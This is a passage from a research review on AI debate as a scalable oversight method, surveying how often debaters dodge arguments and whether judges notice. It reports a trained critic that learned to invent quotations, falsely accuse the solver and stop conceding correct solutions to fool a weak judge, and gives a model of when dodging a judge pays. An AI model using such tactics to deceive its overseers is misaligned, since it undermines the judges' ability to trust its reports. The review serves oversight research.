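The table gives only percentages, but every figure for debates is consistent with a total of 24, which is also about 16% of 154. If the total was 24, "lack of clash" applied to about five debates.

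The figure of five in 24 covers only debates that ended in a wrong verdict, so it doesn't show how often debaters fail to answer overall. Nobody tagged the other 130 or so debates. The tag would apply to about 3% of all human debates if every honest debater in those had answered well, but the true share could be far higher if many of them ignored their opponents and won anyway. The tag also describes whole debates, so it doesn't distinguish a debater who dropped a single crucial argument from one who answered nothing. Michael and colleagues list it among the honest debater's mistakes, so it presumably leaves out dishonest debaters who dodged, which is the most worrying behaviour for oversight. Even for lost debates the figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 40%.

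The 35% figure for repeated quotations also doesn't measure how often debaters fail to answer. Repeating a quotation can be a good answer when the opponent has just misread it, and a debater can use a new quotation every time without ever addressing the opponent's case.

In a quarter of the lost debates, or about six, the judge ended the debate after the opening statements, before either debater could reply. Some apparent failures to answer therefore result from the judge stopping early.

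### No newer ratings

Nobody appears to have repeated the clash rating with newer models. Carro and colleagues recorded the accuracy and confidence of judges who read debates by Claude Opus 4.5 in 2026, but reported no rating of the replies. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts from 2026 models to see whether judges checked the debaters' claims, not whether the debaters answered each other. Others have measured repetition in debates between 2026 models, but repetition is only one way to fail to answer an argument.

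The direct evidence on how often debaters fail to answer is limited to two average ratings and about five tagged debates, all from 2023. Models have improved so much since GPT-4 that its score is a poor guide to how current debaters behave. The possible causes are better documented, though several of the studies had no opponent or judge.

### Too little room to reply

Some failures to answer result from the debate format. The human debates of 2023 averaged 2.7 rounds, so more than a third of all rounds were openings in which nobody could reply. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used two rounds in which both sides spoke simultaneously, so only the second-round speeches, half of the total, could answer the opponent.

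But turn order can't explain why GPT-4 scored below people. Its debates ran for 3.8 rounds on average under the same rules, so a larger share of its speeches than of people's had something to answer.

Length limits make failures to answer more likely, because a debater must divide a short speech between attacking the other case and building its own. In 2023, human debaters used 88% of the characters available to them, which suggests that the limit often forced them to leave something out. GPT-4 used only 79%, so lack of space explains its failures to answer less well than it explains theirs.

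Longer speeches aren't an obvious remedy. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic of mathematical solutions in 2026, they needed the word limit to stop it from winning by length alone, but they acknowledge that the limit also kept it from explaining subtle errors properly. A critic that finds a mistake halfway through a long derivation may need more than 150 words to show a weak judge why it matters, whereas pointing out something simpler takes fewer.

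### Defending a side one does not believe

Most experiments assign one debater to the wrong answer. A person defending a wrong answer may have no good reply to the opponent's best point, and it seems natural to expect the same of a model that "knows" its side is wrong.

Some models don't really argue for their assigned side. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that models trained on human feedback often refuse to defend incorrect positions. In their 2026 debates, Carro and colleagues worried that two debaters trained to be truthful might drift towards the same position and express it in different words, so they required each to keep to reasoning that fitted its assigned side. Without a rule like this, the debaters can end up agreeing without having refuted anything.

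In 2023, GPT-4 was also bad at defending wrong answers. When it was the only adviser, judges reached the right answer 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong one and 74% if it argued for the right one. Judges with a human adviser were more accurate when the adviser argued for the right answer, and humans defending a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's weakness was partly a side effect of training it to be helpful and honest.

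Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested the role of belief more directly. They asked four models 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked each question five times and treated a model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. The models debated these with a weaker model as judge.

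Debaters persuaded the judge more often when they defended what they believed, which fits the idea that disbelief hinders debaters. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments that the same model had written on the same question, one for its own view and one against, it tended to rate the argument against that view higher, especially for clarity and relevance.

The models' arguments didn't seem less relevant when they argued for something they didn't believe, so the study gives little support to the idea that models dodge because they don't believe what they're arguing. It doesn't rule the idea out, because an argument can be highly relevant to the question and still ignore the opponent. The questions also had no agreed answers, so a debater on the "wrong" side could usually find something reasonable to say, whereas in a factual debate there may be no reasonable argument for that side.

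### Confidence that keeps rising

A debater that believes it is winning has little reason to answer its opponent's best argument. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models argued 60 policy debates, each with an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each of its speeches, a model privately stated its chance of winning.

After the opening speeches, before either side had read the other's case, debaters put their chances of winning at 72.9% on average. The average should have been 50%, since only one side can win. By the closing speeches it had risen to 83.3%, though reading the opponent's arguments should have lowered it. In 61.7% of debates, both sides ended up putting their chances at 75% or more.

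A model might reasonably expect to beat a weaker one, so Prasad and Nguyen also had each model debate a copy of itself. The models' confidence that they would win still rose during the debate, from 64.1% to 75.2%. When they were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their confidence rose from 50% to 57.1%.

In the study's rebuttal round, each debater had to quote the opponent's exact claim before answering it. The study shows that a model can quote an opposing argument, answer it and become more confident that it will win. This suggests that requiring quotation won't make a debater recognize that an argument weakens its case. Without the rule, overconfident debaters would presumably reply less, but this study doesn't show that, and nobody seems to have measured the connection.

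People are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average, though individual estimates varied much more than the models' did. Pilot debates for the 2023 experiment continued until both sides agreed to stop, and they often ended too early because honest debaters overestimated how strong their arguments looked to someone who hadn't read the story.

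### Training on the verdict

Researchers usually train a debater by rewarding it for convincing the judge. Arnesen and colleagues did this in 2024 with a small open model, Llama 3 8B, in hidden-information debates of the kind used the year before. They first trained it to imitate transcripts that included the 2023 human debates in which judges had rated clash at 2.5. They then had it debate itself. At each of its turns, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. Training pushed the model towards whichever speech left the judge more confident in the model's side at the end, whether or not it answered the opponent.

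After training, the debater beat its untrained version 82.5% of the time and quoted nearly twice as many words, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. But the improvement seems to have had little to do with replies. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge speeches for both answers by advisers who had never seen each other's arguments, and the judge was right 75% of the time, against 77% for real debates. The judge was also just as accurate after one-turn debates, which allowed no replies, as after two-turn debates.

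They offer two explanations: either the debaters weren't meaningfully refuting each other, or they were and it didn't help the judge. In both cases, training did little to reward good replies. One of their transcripts contains plenty of apparent refutation. Each debater opens its second speech by accusing the other, in nearly identical sentences, of misinterpreting a character's words. The model was much weaker than those now in use, so current debaters may not learn the same habits.

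More recent evidence comes from Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training experiment, in which a critic received a higher reward the less the judge believed the solver. Early in training the critic often admitted that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions, because the reward had overridden the instruction.

The trained critic relied on two tactics. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing, and it quibbled over the wording of the problem, for instance whether a number should be real or complex. Such a quibble is a peripheral rebuttal if the answer would be the same either way. Quibbling seldom won a majority of the judge's votes, but the critic had no better argument when the solution was correct, and even a minority of votes earned some reward. The judge voted eight times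 on each solution and the critic's reward was its share of the votes, so convincing the judge once earned an eighth of the full reward.

### More claims than anyone can answer

A debater may also gain by making new claims instead of replying to old ones. The main evidence comes from one-to-one persuasion, where nobody argues the other side, so applying it to debate is an extrapolation.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in text conversations about British political issues. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had eight hours of paid preparation. The AI systems still shifted people's views by 4.6 percentage points more. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95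 seconds.

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters by letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The coached debaters made more factual claims per conversation, but the AI was still more persuasive. The two were equally persuasive only when the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 51 words, sent after a human-like delay. Because the researchers imposed both limits together, the experiment can't separate their effects, but it suggests that much of the AI's advantage came from how much information it could deliver.

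*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) examined the link between persuasion and the number of factual claims a model makes. That number may be growing. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer chatbot made 2.01 checkable claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the earlier research by Hackenburg and colleagues. The newer model is the most obvious reason for the difference, although the comparison wasn't controlled.

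If judges respond as these participants did, extra claims might persuade them directly and could also overwhelm the opponent. Suppose a claim takes 15 words to make and 30 to refute. A debater with 100 words can make six claims, and the opponent would need 180 words to refute them all. With the same limit, the opponent has to leave some unanswered, and the debater can then point to those. Equal word limits stop one side from writing more, as the unconstrained AI did, but they don't remove the imbalance between making a claim and refuting it.

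### When a dodge pays

A simple hypothetical model shows how these pressures combine. Suppose a debater faces a strong argument and must either answer it or dodge. If it answers, it wins with probability *a*. If it dodges, it wins with probability *u* when the judge doesn't notice and *n* when the judge does. Assume that *n* < *a* < *u*, so dodging works better than answering if the judge doesn't notice and worse if the judge does.

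Let *d* be the chance that the judge notices. Dodging is the better choice when

(1 − *d*)*u* + *dn* > *a*

which rearranges to

*d* < (*u* − *a*) / (*u* − *n*)

If *a* = 0.3, *u* = 0.5 and *n* = 0.1, the threshold is 0.2 divided by 0.4, or one half. A debater who answers wins 30% of the time. Dodging raises that to 40% if the judge notices a quarter of dodges, but lowers it to 20% if the judge notices three quarters, so the debater should dodge in the first case and answer in the second.

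The threshold depends on how good the available answer is. For a debater with a stronger reply, such as *a* = 0.45, it falls to one eighth, so answering is worthwhile even with a fairly inattentive judge. Debaters are mostly tempted to dodge when they have no good answer, so a judge who spots a dodge is right to hold it against them. The threshold also depends on the penalty for a noticed dodge. If the judge hardly penalizes it, so that *n* is 0.25 instead of 0.1, the threshold rises from one half to four fifths.

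An opponent can point out a dodge to the judge by saying, for example, "They never explained the invoice." Suppose the judge would notice 30% of dodges without help, and the opponent's complaint alerts the judge to 40% of the rest. Detection then rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 58%. The dodger's chance of winning drops from 38% to about 27%, below the 30% it would have had by answering.

Pointing out a dodge only works if someone can speak after it, so in the final speech the detection rate falls back to 30% and dodging becomes advantageous again.

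It also works only if the judge can tell a fair complaint from a false one, because an opponent could accuse a debater of dodging after a good answer. If such accusations succeed often enough to cut the value of answering from 0.3 to 0.2, the threshold detection rate rises to 75%. A rate of 58% is then too low, and dodging becomes the better choice again.

Something similar happened when Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic learned to invent quotations and to claim falsely that the solver had misread the problem, which easily fooled the judge. When the researchers gave the solver a turn to respond, the judge focused on the mathematics again and its verdicts stayed reliable for longer, although the solver spent part of that turn making accusations and writing in capital letters. The extra turn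 had not helped with the stronger judge. Nobody measured detection rates in these runs, but the model would predict this pattern if an objection helps most when the judge would otherwise have missed the problem.

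## How often people fail to answer each other in real disagreements

Oversight experiments have produced few figures on how often debaters answer each other, so studies of ordinary disagreement could supply a useful baseline. Researchers have coded election campaigns and arguments between volunteer editors, and people who disagree about AI have published long exchanges. None of these settings combines a less informed judge with a question that has a known answer, so the findings apply to oversight only by analogy. Researchers also use words such as "engagement" and "dialogue" for several different things, some of which require much less than answering an argument.

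### Rival candidates and shared topics

Sigelman and Buell (2004) found in *Avoidance or Engagement?* that the two sides in US presidential campaigns from 1960 to 2000 usually emphasised much the same issues. They analysed a very large set of statements by the major-party candidates and their spokespeople to test the common complaint that the two sides in US election campaigns talk past each other.

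Engagement in this sense requires only that both campaigns spend time on the same issues. A hypothetical calculation shows how little that demands. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of one candidate's statements that concern issue *i*, and *q*ᵢ the rival's share. A simple measure of overlap adds up the smaller of the two shares for every issue:

overlap = Σ min(*p*ᵢ, *q*ᵢ)

Suppose one candidate devotes 40% of her statements to taxes, 30% to schools and 30% to defence, while her rival devotes 30%, 30% and 40%. Their topics overlap by 90%, and the figure would be the same whether they rebutted each other line by line or had never heard each other speak. If she promises lower taxes and he promises simpler tax forms, both statements count towards the overlap, though neither answers the other.

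One theory holds that candidates should avoid many of their rivals' issues, because voters trust each party more on certain issues. In *An Examination of Issue Convergence in Candidate Television Advertising* (2006), Kaplan, Park and Ridout compared this theory with television advertisements from US Senate races between 1998 and 2002. Opposing candidates discussed the same issues more often than earlier research had indicated. They did so more in close races, and less when one side had much more money than the other.

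Timing gives slightly better evidence of whether candidates reply to each other. *Despite worries to the contrary the evidence suggests that candidates do engage* (2015), an article on a London School of Economics blog, describes a study of 93 Senate campaigns and 51 issues. The article reports that when one candidate aired more advertisements on an issue, the opponent tended to air more on it too, though the opponent's increase was only a fraction of the original one. This pattern doesn't prove that the candidates were responding to each other, since an event such as a factory closure could lead both to advertise about jobs in the same week.

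Candidates overlap much less under a stricter definition, which requires both to address the same issue in the same media market, where the same viewers could see both. LSE (2014) describes research that applied this test to all the advertisements that the presidential candidates aired in the 2000 and 2004 general elections and found overlap on only three issues. Two campaigns can therefore have similar priorities nationally while few voters hear both sides of a question.

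Hearing both sides did not reliably help voters either. *Issue Convergence Is Nothing More Than Issue Convergence*, which uses a weekly measure from the same two elections, found that what scholars call dialogue was as likely to harm voters as to help them. When both candidates discussed an issue, people with little interest in politics seemed to become confused, and misinformation misled them more easily. The title is fair, because two candidates can advertise on the same subject without answering each other.

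The shared-topic standard is almost useless for AI debate because the question sets the topic in advance, so nearly every debate would pass. The debate about Pashkov's arms sale would score well because both debaters talked about Pashkov and the Cubans throughout, even though one of them never disputed the other's explanation of the invoice.

Televised presidential debates look like a closer match, because the candidates share a stage and can hear each other. The 2015 LSE article says candidates often talk past each other in these debates, but gives no count. Many scholars regard the events as joint press conferences. Journalists ask most of the questions, so a candidate can ignore the rival while answering the journalist, or evade the journalist while attacking the rival. A coder has to count these failures separately, because only ignoring the rival corresponds to a missing reply in an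 oversight debate.

### Disputes between volunteer editors

Wikipedia's editors argue in writing, on public talk pages attached to the articles, and they usually want a particular sentence changed or kept. As De Kock and Vlachos explain in *I Beg to Differ* (2021), an editor who thinks an article is inaccurate or biased can add a dispute tag to it. If discussion fails, the editors can ask a volunteer to mediate, but only after showing that they have recently discussed the matter at length. Researchers can therefore see both what the editors wrote and whether they asked for a mediator.

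In 2022 De Kock and Vlachos labelled the tactics in 213 of these disputes, which contained 3,865 comments. Their scheme combines a version of Graham's ranking with moves he left out, such as asking a question or clarifying an earlier comment. Applying it is far more demanding than checking whether comments share a topic, because a coder has to work out how each comment responds to the one it answers.

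*An LLM Feature-based Framework for Dialogue Constructiveness Assessment* (2024) predicts which Wikipedia disputes will end in a request for mediation, based on the editors' tactics, politeness, collaboration and style. Mediation is convenient to predict but a poor measure of whether editors answer each other. Two editors may respond to each other's every point and still need a mediator, while a dispute in which nobody listens may end quietly because one of them gives up.

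*Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023) gives figures for individual kinds of reply on Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia that stores facts as structured data. It coded the posts in 21 controversial discussion threads, sometimes giving a long post more than one code.

| What the post did | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Challenged a view with a counterexample | 33% |
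| Challenged a view by proposing an alternative | 14% |
| Supported a view with an example | 10% |
| Disagreed without giving a reason, usually in a vote | 8% |
| Agreed without giving a reason, usually in a vote | 5% |

Posts with a counterexample outnumbered posts that simply disagreed by about four to one, which suggests that these editors usually gave reasons when they objected. But the "counterexamples" included rules, established practices and similar cases, and an editor could aim one at the main question or at somebody else's opinion. Suppose one editor wants to list a town as founded in 1200 because a charter mentions it that year, and another replies that a neighbouring town's entry relies on archaeology. The reply counts as a counterexample even though the charter may still be the best evidence for this town.

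A more basic limitation of counting posts is that it misses unanswered arguments, because they get no reply to count. If a thread contains ten arguments and five of them get one direct reply each, every reply is direct, but only 50% of the arguments are answered. A study that codes replies can show how people answer, but to find the unanswered arguments, someone must first list all the arguments.

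### Long arguments about AI

Disagreements about AI risk are useful here because some participants have made unusual efforts to understand each other. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published an adversarial collaboration, a study in which 22 people on opposing sides worked together to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent track records, put it at 0.12%.

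The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and focused on ones that would be settled by 2030. Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best cruxes they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or one percentage point out of roughly twenty.

This result suggests that persistent disagreement is not a reliable sign of bad replies. These people had time, goodwill and a shared task, and their estimates still ended up more than a hundredfold apart. Some of the gap may be deep disagreement in Fogelin's sense. An oversight experiment has the opposite problem, since a judge may change sides after a reply that didn't answer the argument.

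A more recent conversation contained less disagreement than its host expected. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviews Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. The two guests differed mainly on the chance that AI will speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%, but both thought either figure was high enough to require a serious plan.

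Early in the conversation, Patel described Kokotajlo as believing that AI is likely to kill everyone within the next few years. Kokotajlo corrected this in one turn, saying that he doesn't expect everyone to be dead in a couple of years, but that people will probably lose control to misaligned AI systems by then unless AI companies slow down substantially. Patel had left out the condition and made the outcome more extreme. If an opponent had based a rebuttal on his summary, it would have been a straw man, even if the mistake was innocent.

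A reply can be direct without being polite. In October 2026 the writer Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined, saying that such debates are confrontational and don't help people find the truth, and offered a list of arguments instead. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) answers them in order and promises to impugn Pinker's honour afterwards.

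Pinker opens by arguing that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that can be extrapolated to omniscience. He says any real system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander quotes this in full and answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that he needs no stronger claim to make his case. He also gives evidence that abilities tend to rise together across animal species and generations of AI.

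The letter is angry, but these replies are direct. The evidence about abilities counts against a premise, and the point about GPT-6 is in effect an objection that Pinker attacked a stronger claim than Alexander makes. It is less clear whether Pinker attacked a straw man, because he was describing doom scenarios in general, and some of those scenarios may well assume something close to omniscience. The comparison between GPT models doesn't address Pinker's point that the need for experiments would limit even a very intelligent system. A coder who gave the whole argument one label would miss that it answers some of Pinker's points and not others.

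### Sorting a real exchange

In August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes at a research conference. Yudkowsky has long argued that superhuman AI is likely to be catastrophic, and Irving was the lead author of the 2018 debate proposal. *Transcript*, published by the LessWrong user gustaf (2026), begins with a survey of their disagreements. Yudkowsky suggested they take turns stating beliefs the other might reject. The listener would hold a hand near the floor for slight disagreement and high in the air for strong disagreement, and afterwards they would choose what to discuss in depth.

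Yudkowsky began with the difficulty of superalignment, the problem of making AI systems safe when they are much more capable than people. He thought that current human institutions, or anything close to them, could not solve it. Irving raised his hand, then corrected himself and indicated strong disagreement.

The sorting procedure doesn't work well on this exchange, because Yudkowsky had stated a conclusion without yet arguing for it, and a raised hand gives no reason against it. Scoring this as a bare assertion met by a bare contradiction would be unfair to both men, since the survey was meant to find topics worth arguing about. The survey could prevent a lot of wasted effort, because each speaker hears the other state his own position before attacking it. But hand height shows only how strongly someone disagrees. Two people could signal strong disagreement about what is "beyond the reach"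 of institutions when one means that success is impossible and the other means that it is unlikely.

A written exchange about AI debate provides more material for the procedure. It comes from the comments on *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment plans*, a dialogue between Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Yudkowsky takes no part in the turns described here, so they don't show how well he answers people. The labels illustrate the method, and another reader might reasonably choose different ones.

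Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, objected that AI debaters that are really trying to win will probably think of escaping their restrictions and hacking the judge or each other. He argued that debaters that aren't really trying won't be capable enough to do anything that matters much for the world's safety.

Shah answered that he was imagining debaters who don't try to win in that extreme sense, and that he didn't see why this would make them weak, since people don't try that hard either and are very capable. The reply disputes a claim in Byrnes's own words, so it passes step 3. If Shah is right, debaters could be both safe and useful, and the dilemma fails. The reply therefore counts as an attack on a premise under step 4.

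Byrnes conceded that he had been wrong to present the two options as the only ones, because an AI could be trying to win while respecting the spirit of the rules. But he still claimed that a sufficiently capable AI must be trying to do something, and argued that in the simplest version of debate, it would most likely be trying to do something destructive.

The procedure has no label for a concession because its first step is to identify what a reply disputes. This is a flaw. Byrnes's comment conceded the part of the argument that Shah had weakened and stated what remained, which responded to Shah more fully than many rebuttals would have. A coder should record a concession separately and count the argument it responds to as answered.

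Shah then asked why the destructive outcome was likely, given that it doesn't seem to have arisen in humans. He was attacking the conclusion with a counterexample. Byrnes replied that humans are social animals whose innate rewards encourage them to care about others and fit in, whereas the reward in a simple debate encourages winning and gives an AI no comparable reason to dislike taking over the world. Byrnes accepted what Shah said about humans but denied that it tells us much about debaters, so his reply is an undercut.

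Byrnes and Shah had begun with what looked like a dispute about whether debate could work at all. By this point Byrnes was defending a probability above 50% that the AI's motives would be destructive. Shah said a 50% chance of doom in his scenario seemed plausible, and that his own figure might be 30% but was very unstable. He said the two of them didn't disagree all that much.

The thread also contains several misreadings. Byrnes assumed that Shah's objection had nothing to do with capability windows, the ranges in which an AI is powerful enough to help but not to take over. Shah replied that they were entirely part of his objection. Another commenter asked how Shah's plan would limit the strategies an AI considers. Shah said he had no such plan and was describing a future in which humanity recklessly takes a large risk and happens to survive. Under step 3, the commenter's question rests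 on a straw man, although the commenter had written "If that's the plan", which made the mistake easy for Shah to correct.

The dispute was only partly about words. Shah used "trying" to mean a pursuit of victory so extreme that it would include taking over the world, while the other commenter wanted it to cover any deliberate choice of strategy. They later found a similar problem with "reflexive", which one person applied to actions and Shah applied to thinking. If they drop the word "trying", as in Chalmers's test, they still disagree about how wide a range of strategies an AI must search before it can do something important, and whether a search that wide would include dangerous strategies.

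### Which rates can be compared

None of these figures can be compared with the lack-of-clash tags from the 2023 oversight debates, because they measure different things. The campaign studies measure attention to issues, the Wikidata study counts posts, and the Forecasting Research Institute measured changes in belief. It would be meaningless, for example, to compare the 33% of posts in which Wikidata editors offer counterexamples with the 21% of lost debates tagged for lack of clash.

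Comparisons within a single study are safer, and the one most relevant to incentives is between close and lopsided Senate races. Candidates in close races discussed more of the same issues, perhaps because neither wanted to leave a popular subject to the other. Stronger incentives to win may therefore make AI debaters pay more attention to what the opponent is talking about. This doesn't show that they would also answer the opponent's arguments, since a candidate can run an advertisement on taxes without responding to anything the rival said about them.

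In the exchanges about AI, people behave in ways that training on a judge's verdict would tend to discourage. Byrnes could concede half of his dilemma and lose only the point. The same concession would reduce the reward of a debater trained to win, and the mathematics critic that Kenton and colleagues trained in 2026 learned to stop admitting that solutions were correct. People who write thoughtful comments on a specialist forum are also far from typical, so these exchanges probably make even human disagreement look better than it usually is.

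People in public contests face pressures more like those on a trained debater. Alexander agrees with Pinker that debating in person is bad for finding the truth, and says he wanted a debate partly to watch Pinker squirm. Coders could produce a useful human baseline by listing each side's arguments in such contests and checking which ones the other side answered.

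## Whether human judges notice an unanswered argument

Debaters can benefit from dodging an argument if judges often miss the dodge, or notice it and don't mind. No published experiment appears to have planted unanswered arguments in an oversight debate and counted how many human judges noticed them. In the 2023 debates, judges had overlooked a clear argument in 38% of the cases they got wrong, but this figure doesn't measure how often they failed to notice that an argument went unanswered. The closest evidence comes from mock political debates, short written exchanges and a 2026 experiment in which some AI-written speeches used manipulative rhetoric.

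### Answering a question nobody asked

In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton (2011) tested whether listeners notice when a politician answers the wrong question. The second speaker in their mock debate always gave the same answer about universal health care, but the question was about health care for some listeners and illegal drugs for others. In one experiment, another group heard a question about the War on Terror. Listeners then picked the question's topic from a list of four, and Rogers and Norton counted the dodge as detected if the listener picked correctly.

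When 48 other people read the answer on its own, 94% matched it with the health care question.

| Experiment | What listeners heard | Recalled the question |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to listeners (333 people, online video) | Right question answered, no special instructions | 88% |
| | Similar question answered, no special instructions | 39% |
| | Similar question answered, told to consider whether they liked the speakers | 25% |
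| | Similar question answered, told to check whether the speakers answered | 69% |
| Size of the mismatch (243 people, audio in a laboratory) | Right question answered | 82% |
| | Similar question answered | 54% |
| | Very different question answered | 70% |
| Delivery (275 people, online video) | Right question answered fluently | 84% |
| | Right question answered haltingly | 84% |
| | Similar question answered fluently | 67% |
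| Question on screen (288 people, online video) | Right question answered, no text | 85% |
| | Similar question answered, no text | 39% |
| | Right question answered, text on screen | 95% |
| | Similar question answered, text on screen | 88% |

Many of the listeners who missed the dodge misremembered the question, inferring it from the speaker's answer. In the first experiment, 40% of everyone who heard the speaker dodge the question about drugs believed it had been about health care.

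Lucky guesses inflate the detection rates, but probably by less than the 25 percentage points that choosing at random from four topics would suggest. Across the whole first experiment, 45% of those who heard the dodge correctly chose drugs, 40% chose health care, and 15% chose one of the other two topics. If guesses fell evenly on the three topics the speaker hadn't discussed, luck accounts for seven or eight points of the 45%.

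Listeners spotted a larger mismatch more easily, and they rated the speaker lower for it. They used a six-point scale that combined trust, liking, honesty and ability. He averaged 3.46 when he answered the right question, 3.28 when he dodged the question about drugs and 2.75 when he dodged the one about terrorism. The difference between the first two scores is not statistically significant, so switching to a nearby topic lowered his rating little or not at all.

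Rogers and Norton also compared a fluent dodge with a clumsy answer. In one version, the speaker answered the right question but filled his speech with pauses, "um"s and "uh"s. Listeners remembered the question just as well but rated him only 2.78, against 3.24 for the fluent dodge. A debater who answers awkwardly might therefore do worse than one who changes the subject fluently. Written debates remove the pauses, but clumsy prose may have a similar effect.

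None of these rates is a reliable estimate of how often debate judges notice an unanswered argument. Listeners detected the same dodge in the same video 39% of the time in two experiments and 67% in another, and Rogers and Norton don't explain the difference.

### Attention to the speaker

Rogers and Norton think listeners miss dodges because they are busy deciding whether they like and trust the speaker. People have limited attention, and they automatically spend some of it on this when they meet someone new. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation assume the other person is cooperating, which includes saying relevant things. A distracted listener therefore gives the benefit of the doubt to any answer that sounds roughly on topic.

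The first experiment gives this account some support. Listeners without instructions did about as badly as those told to think about whether they liked the speakers, which suggests that people evaluate the speaker by default. The difference between 39% and 25% was not statistically significant, but with only about 50 people in each group, that is weak evidence that the two groups were doing the same thing. The improvement among listeners told to check the answers is more convincing.

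Even that improvement may partly reflect memory. The listeners looking for dodges knew they would have to recall the questions, which gave them a reason to memorise them. Those who saw the question on screen had longer to read it. Rogers and Norton's test measures whether people remember the question, and a person can remember it without realising that the speaker never answered it.

A judge in an oversight debate is more likely to lose track of an argument made several hundred words earlier than to forget the question, since both debaters keep returning to it. Both debaters also discuss the same story or problem, so a dodge will usually sound close to an answer, and those were the dodges that listeners missed. But a judge with a transcript can go back and check, and can't be charmed by a debater's face or voice.

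### How readers react to straw men

Experiments on straw men use written arguments, which makes them more like oversight debates. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026) reviews the earlier ones and adds three more. In the earliest, Bizer, Kozak and Holterman (2009) asked people to choose between two fictitious candidates for public office after reading a statement from each. In some versions, one statement contained a straw man. The straw man made no difference overall, but it helped the candidate who used it when participants believed the election was in a distant state, and had no effect when they believed it was in their own.

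Bizer and colleagues concluded that straw men work better on people who aren't reading carefully. If so, a judge with something at stake should be harder to fool. But the result is about which candidate people preferred, so it doesn't show how many noticed the distortion.

*What makes a straw man acceptable?* (Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald, 2019) reports three experiments in French. Readers accepted a straw man more readily when it distorted a speaker's reasons than when it distorted the speaker's overall position. Readers were less accepting when the distorted claim began with *puisque* (roughly "since"), which presents what follows as something the opponent has already said. Schumann and colleagues think the word alerted readers to check whether the opponent had really said it.

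Their third experiment compared distortions that stayed close to the original wording with looser ones. If a speaker says that having a child brings a lot of financial charges, a close distortion replies as if the speaker had said "financial ruin", and a looser one replies as if the speaker cared only about money. Readers accepted the closer distortion more readily. This is a problem for judges, because a debater who repeats most of the opponent's sentence appears to be engaging with it.

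Schumann and colleagues judged whether readers had noticed a straw man by whether they agreed with the reply and found it coherent and proportionate. Readers could dislike a reply for other reasons, so these results are better evidence of which straw men readers dislike than of which ones they recognise.

Younis measured some of these reactions separately. Participants read six exchanges in which Speaker A gives two arguments for donating to one charity and Speaker B then argues for another. Speaker B either starts by restating A's case accurately, starts by distorting it, or goes straight to the argument for the second charity. That argument is the same in all three versions.

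When Younis asked 81 people directly how accurately B had represented A, they rated the distortions 2.54 on a seven-point scale and the accurate versions 4.88. Three separate groups of 200 people rated the exchanges without any prompt to look for distortion. They found B less trustworthy after a distortion, by between a third and two fifths of a point, and less reasonable, by about seven tenths of a point. In these studies, ordinary people did object to breaches of the Standpoint Rule, a question that van Eemeren and Garssen's account of the earlier fallacy experiments had left open.

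But the distortion had no significant effect on whether readers agreed with B or which charity they would choose. Younis suggests that readers judged B's conduct separately from the strength of B's argument. Doing so is sensible when choosing a charity, but it is a problem when debate is used for oversight, because a debater loses nothing by seeming unreasonable if the judge still picks its answer.

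Readers also found Speaker B about as trustworthy and reasonable when B ignored both of A's arguments as when B summarised them fairly. B didn't try to rebut them in either version, so the experiment can't show how much credit a real answer would have earned. Under the sorting procedure, B's argument for the second charity also counts as an attack on the conclusion.

A straw man may also affect what readers remember. In *Fallacies and biases*, Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024) showed 20 left-leaning people 30 pairs of political arguments, 20 of which ended in a straw man. In one pair, the first speaker wants to do more for refugees fleeing war, and the second objects to letting "anyone and everyone" into the country. Each argument stayed on screen for about seven seconds. Readers then answered yes-or-no questions about the first argument and made more mistakes when the question used the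 straw man's version of it.

This resembles how listeners misremembered the drugs question as one about health care. However, the correct answer to a question in the straw man's wording was "no", so some of the mistakes could have come from unsure people leaning towards "yes". A judge who can reread the transcript should also be less likely to make such mistakes.

### Debates with one manipulative side

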